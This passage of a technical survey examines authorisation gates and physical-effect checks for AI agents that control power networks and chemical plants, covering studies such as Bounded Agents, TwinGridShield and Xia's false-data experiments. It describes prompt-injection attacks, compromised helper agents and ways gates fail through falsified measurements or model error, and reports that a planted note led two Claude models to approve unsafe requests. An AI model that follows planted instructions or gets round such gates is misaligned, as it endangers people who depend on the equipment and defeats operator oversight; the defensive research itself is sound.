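Translation is another source of error. A Modbus command refers to a numbered address, not to "line 7", so the gate needs an accurate map from addresses to equipment. It also needs each controller's units, because the value 15 might mean 15 MW on one and 1.5 MW on another. A single message can write to a block of adjacent addresses, and a gate that checked only the first would miss the rest. Gu and Zhu consider translation the part of such a system most prone to error. In a safer design, the gate never forwards the agent's message and instead builds its own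 from a short list of commands that engineers have tested.

### What four agent frameworks provide by default

An operator might hope that the software used to build the agent already includes these controls. Dantuluri and Sundi, in an analysis dated 31 August 2026, examined three widely used frameworks and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output and considered four attacks:

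- misusing a permission the agent legitimately holds
- stealing a token and reusing it elsewhere
- gaining extra permissions through a prompt injection
- taking over a helper agent that has more authority than its task needs

They derived eight requirements from these. Delegations should be traceable to a person and should only narrow the authority passed on. Credentials should be short-lived and work only for their holder, and the system should replace keys automatically. Cancellation should take effect promptly, and the log should reveal tampering. Most important, software outside the model should make every authorisation decision.

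| Framework | Method | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None |
| MCP authorisation, July 2026 | Read the specification | Short-lived credentials, and five others in part |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen were open to all four attacks. MCP gives partial protection against stolen tokens, because each token works with only one server. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, so this is a job left to the developer more than a defect. An operator should assume that a framework has no built-in authorisation gate.

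Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills this gap, and they tested only one of the four by running it. Their two summaries of MCP also disagree about key replacement, cancellation and logging. Systems in use may be worse than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication.

Their own broker, about 160 lines of code, blocked all four attacks. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised helper could reach an average of 1.5 actions out of 8,100, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, but this is weak evidence because random guesses would almost never match a signature. They have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

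### Bounded Agents: limits that depend on earlier actions

A gate that judges each command separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of commands. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a model in which the gate also records what the agent has done during the session.

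Each agent has a *scope*, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R* is the set of resources it may use, *A* the types of action, *D* the classes of data and *X* the banned combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the gate combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The person who starts the session declares its purpose as a list of permitted actions and resources, which the agent cannot change. If the agent delegates to a helper, the helper may do only what both the agent's scope and its own allow, and it inherits the bans from both. The session also has six budgets, including those for delegations, irreversible effects and total potential damage.

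The gate requires approval for high-impact actions and blocks every action if it cannot write to its log. On a power network, the log would need a backup, or a full disk could block an urgent command.

Muruaga proves two theorems about this model, though nobody has yet checked the proofs by computer. One is *blast radius monotonicity*. Muruaga gives each resource a damage score and defines an agent's blast radius as the resources in its scope whose scores fit within its remaining damage budget. The theorem states that this set never grows when one agent delegates to another. The proof is that the scope can only shrink, the budget ceiling cannot rise, and each helper inherits the damage already counted against the budget.

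Suppose the example agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.3. It has 0.7 left, so it may still open a line that scores 0.6. If it gives a helper a ceiling of 0.7, the helper inherits the 0.3 already used, so it has only 0.4 left and cannot open that line.

The theorem assumes that the gate tracks all spending and uses the same scores for every agent. It does not guarantee that the blast radius is small, or even that it shrinks. It also covers only a single chain of delegation. If an agent with 0.7 left delegates to two helpers with 0.4 each, they could together spend 0.8 unless the gate counts both against one shared budget.

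*Composition soundness* concerns combinations. It states that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, under these assumptions:

- Each prohibited outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types.
- The ban list includes such a pair for every prohibited outcome.
- The gate checks actions one at a time.
- The ban list does not change during the session.

The agent cannot complete a banned pair of actions, because the gate refuses the second once the first is on record. A similar result covers banned sequences of three or more actions. If the declared purpose lifts the ban on a pair before the session starts, the guarantee does not cover that pair.

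### What the remaining failures show

Muruaga tested the model on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. To imitate a fully compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command straight after the agent's first legitimate one in 609 combinations of task and attack.

| Attack | Success without the gate | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
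| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gate also reduced the share of tasks completed. In 949 combinations with a live model, that share was 13.9 percentage points lower when the gate refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points lower when a simulated person approved those actions.

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the gate. In 14 of them, the attack used the same type of action as the task, so the gate could not distinguish an unwanted calendar entry from a wanted one. In the other four, the ban list lacked the pair "read, then delete". On a separate benchmark, InjecAgent, none of the 544 data-theft attacks succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% did after Muruaga removed a single pair.

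The InjecAgent results on direct harm matter more for a power network. Of 510 such attacks, 60.4% succeeded even with the full ban list, because one permitted action was enough. Opening the hospital's switch on the invented network is also a single action. Muruaga deliberately leaves the details of individual actions to other tools. Bans on combinations of actions can therefore supplement exact limits on targets and amounts but cannot replace them.

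### Two permitted openings that cut off a substation

Suppose lines L7 and L8 on the invented network are both in service, and either can supply the hospital's substation alone. A token permits the agent to open either line for inspection. At 09:00 the agent opens L7, which is safe because L8 carries the load. At 09:20 it opens L8, and the substation loses its supply even though the command passed the same checks.

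Muruaga's bans apply to pairs of different action types, and both commands here have the type "open line". The engineers would have to define "open L7" and "open L8" as separate types and then ban the pair. The gate would then refuse the 09:20 command. But the ban depends on what the agent has done in this session, not on which lines are in service. The alternative is a rule about the current state that allows the agent to open L8 only if L7 is closed and able to carry the load.

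| Before the agent proposes to open L8 | Ban on the pair | Rule on the current state |
|---|---|---|
| It opened L7, which is still open | Refuses, correctly | Refuses, correctly |
| It opened L7 and closed it again | Refuses, a false refusal | Allows, correctly |
| It opened L7 in an earlier session, and L7 is still open | Allows, an unsafe release | Refuses, correctly |
| A relay or an engineer opened L7 | Allows, an unsafe release | Refuses, correctly |

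The state rule is clearly better here, but it needs trustworthy measurements and a physical calculation of the load.

The check can also fail if two helpers propose to open L7 and L8 within the same second. If the gate checks both commands before either switch has moved, it finds the other line closed each time and releases both. Checking commands one at a time does not prevent this, because the switch and its sensor take time to respond. The gate has to treat L7 as open from the moment it releases the command to open it until a later measurement shows otherwise.

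If any one of three lines could supply the substation, the gate needs to refuse only the third opening. Muruaga's longer bans apply to actions in a particular order, so the engineers would need 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 bans, one for each order. Banning pairs would be simpler but would block some safe openings.

### Checking the rules with a solver or a model checker

Testing alone can hardly show that the gate meets the failure budget for the invented network. A proof can cover every case, but only for the property the engineers have written down.

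Engineers can analyse policies with an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values could make a set of logical statements true. Muruaga describes its use in Progent, a system for controlling agents' permissions. When someone changes a policy, Progent uses the solver to classify the change. It automatically applies a change that only narrows permissions, but requires approval for one that widens them.

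The solver looks for a command that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If someone lowers the limit on G1 from 2 MW to 1 MW, that command would need an amount *x* with *x* ≤ 1 and *x* > 2. No such amount exists, so the change only narrows the policy. If someone instead raises the limit from 2 MW to 3 MW, the solver can return a newly permitted command, such as one for 2.5 MW.

Engineers could also use a solver to check whether a template permits any command that opens L8 while L7 is open. The check would cover every command the template allows, provided the formulas match the rules in the gate, but it would not show that the engineers had thought of every hazard. Solvers handle simple limits like these quickly, so most of the work is writing the rules and hazards as formulas, which takes skill.

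A *model checker* explores every state that a model of the gate and the network can reach. It is well suited to finding errors that depend on timing, such as the two simultaneous openings, and it reports the exact sequence of steps that causes the failure. Doshi and colleagues ran a limited version of this search.

Proving the gate correct is difficult because the network has so many possible states. Twenty switches that are each open or closed have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and forty have about a trillion. Engineers can model one substation at a time, but then they assume that the rest of the network does not affect it. The proof covers only the model, so the real gate could still contain a programming error.

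### The Petri-net harness

A model checker tests rules that engineers have already written. Gu and Zhu instead compute the rules from a description of what must never happen. They use a *Petri net*, a diagram in which *places* hold *marks* and each action consumes some marks and produces others. A mark can represent an approval, a unit of budget or a fact about the system.

Their harness, which plays the role of the gate, executes a proposal only if it passes four checks:

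1. It corresponds to a known action.
2. A separate validator accepts its details.
3. The marks that the action needs are present.
4. The *supervisor*, a table computed in advance, permits the action in the current state.

Each executed action uses up its approval, so an agent cannot use one approval twice, even if it follows instructions planted in a note. The number of executed actions can therefore never exceed the number of approvals.

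On the invented network, a single mark could represent the spare line. Opening L7 or L8 would consume the mark, and closing that line would return it. The gate could then open only one of them at a time but, unlike under the ban on the pair, it could open L8 once L7 was back in service.

The supervisor must also allow for events that it cannot refuse, such as a relay disconnecting a line. The computation removes every state from which such events could lead to a forbidden one. If the engineers forbid every state in which both lines are open, the computation removes all states, because relays could disconnect L7 and then L8 without any command from the agent. The engineers would have to add another source of supply or settle for the weaker claim that the gate never opens one line while the other is out.

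The computation exposed a similar problem in Gu and Zhu's example, an agent that releases software. Once a release had started, it would finish even if someone declared a freeze in the meantime, so no safe supervisor could allow any release. A final publishing step that the supervisor could refuse solved this. A switching procedure on the invented network should also have such a step, so that the gate can stop the procedure after L8 closes and before L7 opens.

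They prove that if the supervisor is safe on the net, the real system stays safe under four assumptions. Each could fail on the invented network:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The net starts in the system's true state | It shows L7 as closed when L7 is open |
| The net and the system change in step | The gate translates "open L7" into a command to L8's switch |
| The forbidden states cover everything unsafe | Nobody included the repair crew in the model |
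| Every command and outside event goes through the gate | The agent reaches a controller directly, or a relay trips and the gate receives no report |

Keeping the net consistent with the system is especially hard with physical equipment. Gu and Zhu require each action to take effect together with its record in the net, with no outside event in between. But a switch takes time to move, and a relay may trip while it is moving, so the model would need a separate state for "opening". The theorem also leaves the details of each action, such as the amount, to the validator, which Gu and Zhu do not analyse.

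Computing the safe states takes time that grows at most with the square of the number of states. The release example has only 32 states, but the number can grow exponentially as engineers add equipment. Once the gate is running, checking the supervisor's decision is a quick table lookup.

In a simulation with a scripted agent, the harness allowed no unauthorised releases, regardless of the rate of prompt injection. It refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per run. The script always continued correctly after a refusal, which a real agent may not do.

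Refusals can cause problems too. In one of Gu and Zhu's calculations, an agent that had run the tests but not the security scan asked to release the software 98% of the time. The most permissive safe supervisor added about 24 refusals per run, while a stricter one that required the scan first added about 1.2. On a power network, a line might be overheating while the agent retries. Williams's draft prevents retries by requiring a new token after each refusal, but this takes up the engineer's time.

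### Zero-knowledge proofs of authorisation

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) uses one to show that a particular request from a particular agent satisfies a policy. The design also ties the proof to the request's circumstances and the policy version, but the prototype does not yet fully do either.

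This could be useful between companies, where a neighbouring network's agent could prove that it meets the invented operator's policy without revealing confidential contracts. Within one company, the gate can usually read the information and check the policy itself, so the proof would add little.

The method depends on sound cryptography, an honest initial set-up and an encoded policy that matches the intended one. The gate must also keep a record of used requests to prevent replays. The formal security arguments are incomplete, and the prototype has had no independent audit. The prototype took about 352 milliseconds to produce a proof and about 309 to verify it. Both figures include the program's start-up time, but the verification time is still about 60 times the five-millisecond target in Williams's sample.

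A valid proof also does not show that the system carried out the request it covers. An agent could obtain a proof for "open L7" and then send "open L8" if it had another path to the equipment. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest addressing this with trusted hardware or verifiable records of execution. Kodathala and colleagues' gate executes its own stored copy of the approved command, so the agent cannot swap in a different one.

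| Method | What it proves | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy analysis with a solver | No permitted command breaks a stated rule, or a change only narrows the policy | The formulas match the gate's rules | Low for simple limits, plus the work of writing formulas |
| Model checking | No sequence in the model reaches a forbidden state | The model matches the gate and the network | Can grow exponentially with the number of devices |
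| Petri-net harness | The running system never reaches an unsafe state | The four in the previous table | Similar growth at design time, then a quick lookup |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One request satisfies the encoded policy | Sound cryptography, honest set-up, correctly encoded policy | About a third of a second each to produce and to verify |

The engineers of the invented network would probably get the most assurance for their effort by running a solver on every template and a model checker on how the gate handles simultaneous commands. They would need to repeat both whenever they changed a template, the gate or the network layout. Neither tool would find a forgotten modem, so they would also need to inspect the installation and repeat the test with the gate switched off.

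## Checking physical effects before a command is released

Even if nobody can bypass the gate and a solver has checked the limits it enforces, the gate can still release a command that overloads a line, as in the earlier example of the storm on the invented network. To prevent this, the gate must predict what each command would do to the equipment in its present state.

### Why a permitted command can still do harm

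The agent may open L8 only if L7 can carry the load. Checking that rule requires a prediction of this kind, because power divides among all the available lines according to their electrical properties, so opening one line can overload another that is not included in the command.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) uses the term "action blindness" for an agent's failure to foresee the physical effects of a command. In one example, an agent receives a tampered work order to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command has the right format and names a real line, but it may cut off part of the network or push another line above its rating.

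Telecommunications operators have the same problem with changes to network settings. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) says operators already have mature tools for checking whether a change would make part of the network unreachable or break a policy. The transition is often harder to check, because a change can cause an outage while it is half complete, even if the final configuration is sound. A gate for such a network should therefore check the intermediate steps too.

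### How TwinGridShield decides

TwinGridShield is a gate that contains a mathematical model of the power network, known as a twin. The agent has no credentials for the equipment and can propose only four things: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at one location, or do nothing. For each proposal, the gate does the following:

1. It checks the format, the target and the range of any numbers.
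2. It takes a read-only snapshot of the network's estimated state.
3. It calculates the state that the command would produce.
4. It checks that the network would stay connected, that every line and generator would stay within its limits, and that the disconnected load would not exceed set budgets.

The release rule is

*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is well formed and *f*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*; otherwise *G*(*x*, *a*) = 0.

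Here *x* is the current state, *a* is the proposed command, *f* is the model's prediction and *S* is the set of states that meet all the limits. The gate releases the command only if *G* = 1. Otherwise it does nothing to the equipment, lists the limits the command would break, and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

The prediction uses a *DC power flow*, a standard approximation in which the flow on a line equals *b*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂), where *b* depends on the line's electrical properties and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends. The program finds the angles at which the power entering each junction equals the power leaving it. The calculation takes a fraction of a millisecond on a small network, but ignores voltage limits.

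Rafy proves that no released command leads to a state outside *S*, under three assumptions:

- Every request to the equipment passes through the gate.
- The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
- The model exactly predicts every quantity that the limits refer to.

The first two amount to complete mediation. The third is never strictly true of real equipment, but the proof depends heavily on it. If the prediction is always right, so is a gate that follows it. The guarantee also covers only the limits written into *S*.

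### Why the gate had no unsafe releases

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with 14 junctions (buses), five generators and 20 branches. The network has no suitable branch ratings, so Rafy set each one at 1.35 times the branch's normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. Rafy ran 1,000 trials with randomly varied loads and simulated an attack in half of them. A random program chose the proposals instead of a language model, with an 84% chance of picking an unsafe one under attack and a 6% chance otherwise.

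| Defence | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format check | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The text filter missed disguised instructions and instructions planted in retrieved procedures. TwinGridShield checks only a command's predicted effect, not the text that led to it, so the disguise made no difference. It also blocked no safe commands.

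The 421 unsafe proposals follow from the 84% setting and don't show how often attackers can mislead a real agent. The result of zero unsafe releases also needs care, because Rafy used the same model, loads and ratings to label commands as unsafe and to decide which ones to release. The gate refused any command for which the model predicted a violation, which was also the definition of an unsafe command, so only a programming error could have produced a result other than zero. The gate would still have scored zero if every rating in the model had been twice the true one.

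The test therefore shows that the code matches its own model, as Rafy acknowledges, but provides no evidence that the model matches a power network.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Rafy's main finding comes from a second experiment, in which the simulated network differed from the gate's unchanged model. In one version, the true load at each junction differed at random from the measured load, by up to a set percentage. In the other, every branch's true rating was lower than its rating in the model. Rafy excluded trials in which the network was already unsafe before the command. The table gives the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate released.

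| Size of the error | Random load errors | Overstated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Overstated ratings did more damage because all the errors were in the same direction, whereas random load errors partly cancelled out. Real measurement errors may not cancel. If one wrong scaling factor made every load read 20% low, the result could be much worse than 5.63%. Ratings can also be wrong without anyone making a mistake, because an overhead line can safely carry less on a hot, still day than on a cold, windy one.

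On the invented network, the failure budget allowed the gate to miss about 1.4 in 100,000 hazardous proposals. With an error in the table, the lowest miss rate was 1.94%, more than 1,000 times that limit. Rafy's ratings and proposals are artificial, so the exact rates won't carry over to another network. But a gap this large suggests an operator should put at least as much effort into the accuracy of the model as into the gate's code.

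The experiments also cover only one command at a time. They leave out voltage limits, rapid changes after a switch moves, cascading failures and outdated records of which lines are in service.

### What a safety margin costs

In another invented case, on a larger network, three equal lines between two substations carry a measured total of 270 MW, or 90 MW each. Each line is rated at 140 MW. An agent proposes to open one of them. The other two would carry 135 MW each, so the gate releases the command.

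If the true load is 5% higher than the measurement, at 283.5 MW, each remaining line carries 141.75 MW, which is above its rating. The release is then unsafe, even though the gate's arithmetic was correct.

To guard against measurement error, the gate could add a 5% margin to every predicted flow. It would then compare 141.75 MW with the rating and refuse the command. However, the gate receives the same 270 MW measurement whether that measurement is right or wrong, so it would also refuse the command when the measurement is right.

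| True load | Flow on each remaining line | Gate with no margin | Gate with a 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 MW | 135 MW | Releases, correctly | Refuses, a false refusal |
| 283.5 MW | 141.75 MW | Releases, an unsafe release | Refuses, correctly |

With a rating *R* and a margin *m*, the gate allows the opening only if the measured load is at most 2*R* ÷ (1 + *m*). This limit is 280 MW with no margin and about 267 MW with a 5% margin. If better measurements let the engineers show that the error never exceeds 1%, they could reduce the margin to 1%, which would raise the limit to 277 MW and allow the command.

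The example also doesn't check whether the network could withstand the loss of any single line after the opening, which grid operators normally require. If one of the two remaining lines failed, the other would have to carry all 270 MW, almost twice its rating. A gate that applied this requirement would block the opening whatever the margin.

### When the gate and the agent share the same data

A margin is weaker still against someone who falsifies the measurements. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local power network with 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage, and the gate had to keep the voltage within 5% of normal. The test was deliberately hard, since every request would bring the voltage close to the upper limit.

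Given accurate data, a gate with a detailed network model approved 3% of the unsafe requests and refused 3% of the safe ones. When an attacker falsified the reports from the solar installations, the same gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it ran the standard tests for bad data. The agent and the gate relied on the same false data, so their agreement added no assurance.

Margins helped, but only when they also refused many safe requests. A margin of 0.5% refused 51% of safe requests and still let through 71% of unsafe ones under attack, because an attacker who knows the margin can allow for it. A margin of 1% let through 22% of unsafe requests but refused every safe one, since all the safe requests were within 1% of the limit.

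Xia's remedy is to check the effect against measurements that the attacker does not control. The gate reads up to four smart meters near the solar installations, adds the voltage rise its model predicts, and refuses the request if any total exceeds the limit. It can also make a quarter or half of the change first and compare the actual rise with the prediction. With both checks, it approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under attack and refused 22% of safe ones.

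How the gate uses the extra readings also matters. When Xia fed the same four readings into the network's overall state estimate, the false data largely outweighed them. With both gates set to the same target for false refusals, that version approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. Neither figure is a worst case, and an attack designed specifically against the improved gate got 20% of unsafe requests through.

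Wrong records were harder to handle than false readings. Power networks have three phases, or sets of wires, and an installation's record may name the wrong one. When it did, the original gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved gate 12%. The smart meters could not fully correct the error because their phase labels came from the same records. On the invented network, a second meter on L7 would be of limited use if the gate relied on the same wrong entry in the equipment register to locate both meters.

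Xia also gave three Claude models access to the meters without a gate. They usually checked the readings unprompted, and none approved an unsafe request in full because of the false data alone. A planted note stating that verification was unnecessary led two of the three models to approve unsafe requests. An agent's own checking is therefore useful, but an operator cannot rely on it as a control.

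### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

The gates described so far block a command and leave the equipment as it was, which does not help an aircraft that is already diving towards the ground. In the *Simplex* architecture, a capable but untrusted controller normally runs the equipment, and a decision module switches to a simple backup controller when necessary. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers verify the backup and the decision module but not the untrusted controller.

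The decision module has to switch while the backup can still recover. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, so it is still in an *allowed* state, but it is not in a *safe* one because no braking can prevent the crash. If the car can slow down at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from the wall, its speed *v* is safe only if

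*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

With *a* = 8 m/s² and *d* = 36 m, the highest safe speed is 24 m/s. The decision module has to act slightly before the car reaches that limit, because the car keeps moving between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the safe region by the most that the state can change in one time step.

The US Air Force's F-16s carry a system of this type, which rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.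 Control-room staff might also switch off a gate that often refused good commands.

Simplex suits equipment with a known safe fallback. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A power network cannot simply stop, because customers such as the hospital depend on it. Its backup would have to be conventional automation, and engineers would have to show which states that automation can recover from.

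The guarantee fails if the backup or the decision module malfunctions (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017), so one version of Simplex runs both on separate hardware. Proving in advance that the backup is safe can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs, which allows the backup to be a complex controller.

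Checking a command's physical effects need not be slow. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex design on a real wheeled robot. They calculated the safe regions beforehand, and the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

### Shielding

A *shield* sits between a controller and the equipment and blocks or replaces any action that would break a safety rule. Researchers developed shields mainly to stop controllers that learn by trial and error from trying dangerous actions while learning. A typical shield uses a precomputed table of the actions that are safe in each state. Gu and Zhu's supervisor for software releases works similarly.

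This suits equipment with a manageable number of distinct states, such as a batch process with fixed steps or a substation with a few switches. It suits continuous quantities less well because engineers must first divide them into ranges. Xia notes that shields and Simplex both depend on the monitor having accurate information about the equipment's state, so false measurements can defeat them too.

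### Control barrier functions

For equipment that moves continuously, a filter can adjust a command instead of refusing it. Engineers define a function *h* of the state *x* that is zero or positive when the equipment is safe and negative when it is not. If *F*(*x*, *u*) is the rate at which the state changes under a command *u*, the filter accepts only commands that satisfy

∇*h*(*x*) · *F*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

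The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*. A simple choice is *α*(*h*) = *γh*, with *γ* a positive constant. The closer the equipment is to the limit, the more slowly the inequality allows it to approach, and at the limit *h* may not fall any further. If some available command always satisfies the inequality, *h* is called a *control barrier function*. If the controller's command would violate the inequality, the filter replaces it with the nearest available command that satisfies it.

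Suppose a tank must not fill above 10 metres. With *h* = 10 − level and *γ* = 0.1 per minute, the level may rise by at most 0.2 metres a minute at 8 metres and 0.05 metres a minute at 9.5 metres. If an agent asks for a flow that would raise the level by 0.3 metres a minute at 8 metres, the filter reduces the flow by a third.

This works well for quantities that an operator can adjust smoothly, such as flow, speed or steering. Hobbs and colleagues list lane keeping, robot arms and walking robots among its uses. It does not suit a circuit breaker, which is either open or closed. Jäger and colleagues also warn that finding a valid *h* is an open problem for many complex systems with limited actuators, and that the filter may find no acceptable command.

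*Chatter* is rapid back-and-forth switching that wears out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with Simplex and describe barrier filters as smooth, but Jäger and colleagues count it as a weakness of barrier filters. Either method could chatter if a noisy measurement keeps crossing a threshold, so engineers should test for it with realistic sensor noise.

| Method | Response to an unsafe command | Suits | Main difficulty |
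|---|---|---|---|
| Predict and refuse | Leaves the equipment as it was | Switching on power networks, changes to telecommunications settings | Accurate data and models |
| Simplex | Hands control to the backup | Vehicles, aircraft and robots with a safe fallback | Showing that the backup can always recover |
| Shielding | Blocks or replaces the action | Batch processes, interlocks, small sets of switches | Too many states on large systems |
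| Control barrier function | Makes the smallest acceptable change | Steering, speed, flow and tank level | Finding a valid function |

An operator can combine these methods. On the invented network, the gate could predict the effect of each switching command while a barrier filter limited how quickly G1 changed its output.

### Simulating repairs proposed by language models

When an agent's task is to respond to a fault in a chemical plant, refusing its proposals leaves the fault in place. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents in this role on simulated plants. Conventional software detects the fault, and language-model agents choose a recovery plan and turn it into commands. The commands are then run in a simulation of the faulty plant, and fixed rules check the result against safety interlocks, operating limits and the time allowed for recovery.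 If the plan fails a check, the agents receive the reasons and try again. If they run out of time or attempts, a fallback takes over.

The researchers used two small models that are now old, and ran each fault ten times per model.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, reduced heat transfer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor, weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
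| Reactor, all faults | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Mixing unit, five faults | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

The last row adds up the results for the individual faults. The paper's own totals for the mixing unit are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, which include ten runs per model that its breakdown does not list. On the reactor, a run counted as a failure if the fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept running.

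On the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a device the plan required, but it sometimes switched on devices it did not require, such as a main pump that was already failing. A token listing the exact devices for each plan would have blocked those commands without any simulation.

Average run times ranged from 33 to 52 seconds, which is acceptable for a slow process but not for one that needs a response in milliseconds. The simulation can test a repair only against faults that someone has already modelled. With a new kind of fault, it may produce a prediction that looks reliable but is based on a model that does not match the plant.

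### Comparing five kinds of check

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a larger study by two of the same researchers, compared ways of checking an agent's proposals in a simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Of the 20 combinations of faults tested, 18 stopped the plant when there was no agent. The agents could not override the plant's 11 automatic protective functions. The table shows how many of the 20 combinations still stopped the plant with an agent.

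| Check on the agent's proposals | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same language model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Those rules plus a simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

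No check was consistently best. For most of the models, having an agent at all made more difference than the choice of check. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. With some of the checks, Vyas and Mercangöz also changed other parts of the system, such as how the agent planned. The large improvement for Llama may therefore have come partly from the forms it had to fill in under the rules.

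Simulation was most useful when a repair helped one part of the plant and harmed another. In one scenario, a drum was leaking, and an agent whose proposals were checked only for format lowered the drum's target level. This drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. With the simulation check, the agent's accepted plan reduced the plant's throughput and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

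Like Rafy's first experiment, these simulations had the advantage of a model that exactly copied the plant and started from its true state. The researchers also paused the plant while the agent and the check were working. When GPT-5 nano made decisions after new events, the average decision took almost two minutes with the simulation check included. The fastest fault took about seven minutes to stop the plant, so conditions on a live plant could have changed considerably before the command arrived.

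In four of the scenarios, the plant's condenser lost most of its cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz searched the agent's permitted actions and found no single one that would keep the plant within its limits. They did not rule out a combination of actions. If no combination works either, the gate should refuse every proposed repair, and the plant needs a controlled shutdown.

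## Testing the agent and its limits together

To test the agent, the limits, the gate and the network data together, the operator has to run the agent on realistic tasks and count how many hazardous actions it proposes and how many of those the gate releases. The operator should keep the gate on during these tests, because a refusal changes what the agent tries next. A solver can check a template and a model checker can search for dangerous sequences, but neither covers all four parts working together.

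### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the gate misses each hazardous proposal with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester can rule out a value of *p* with 95% confidence if it would make a clean run less than 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) < ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

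The gate on the invented network must miss no more than 1.4 in 100,000 hazardous proposals, or about one in 73,000. To show that it meets this limit, engineers must test it on 3 × 73,000 = 219,000 hazardous proposals without a miss. At 73 a year, that would take 3,000 years of normal operation. If the gate misses one, the number of trials needed rises to about 346,000. If the engineers then correct the fault, they must start again because the gate has changed.

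A test computer could send the gate 219,000 prepared commands in 61 hours, at one trial a second, without waiting for real faults. The test would take longer if the agent had to produce the hazardous commands itself. Only 1% of its proposals are hazardous, so it would need to make about 22 million, which would take 1,000 copies of the agent 15 days at one minute per proposal.

The conditions behind the rule are harder to meet than the number:

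- The trials must resemble real use, with each kind of hazard in roughly its real proportion.
- They must be independent. Thousands of small variations on one overloaded line reveal little about the other lines.
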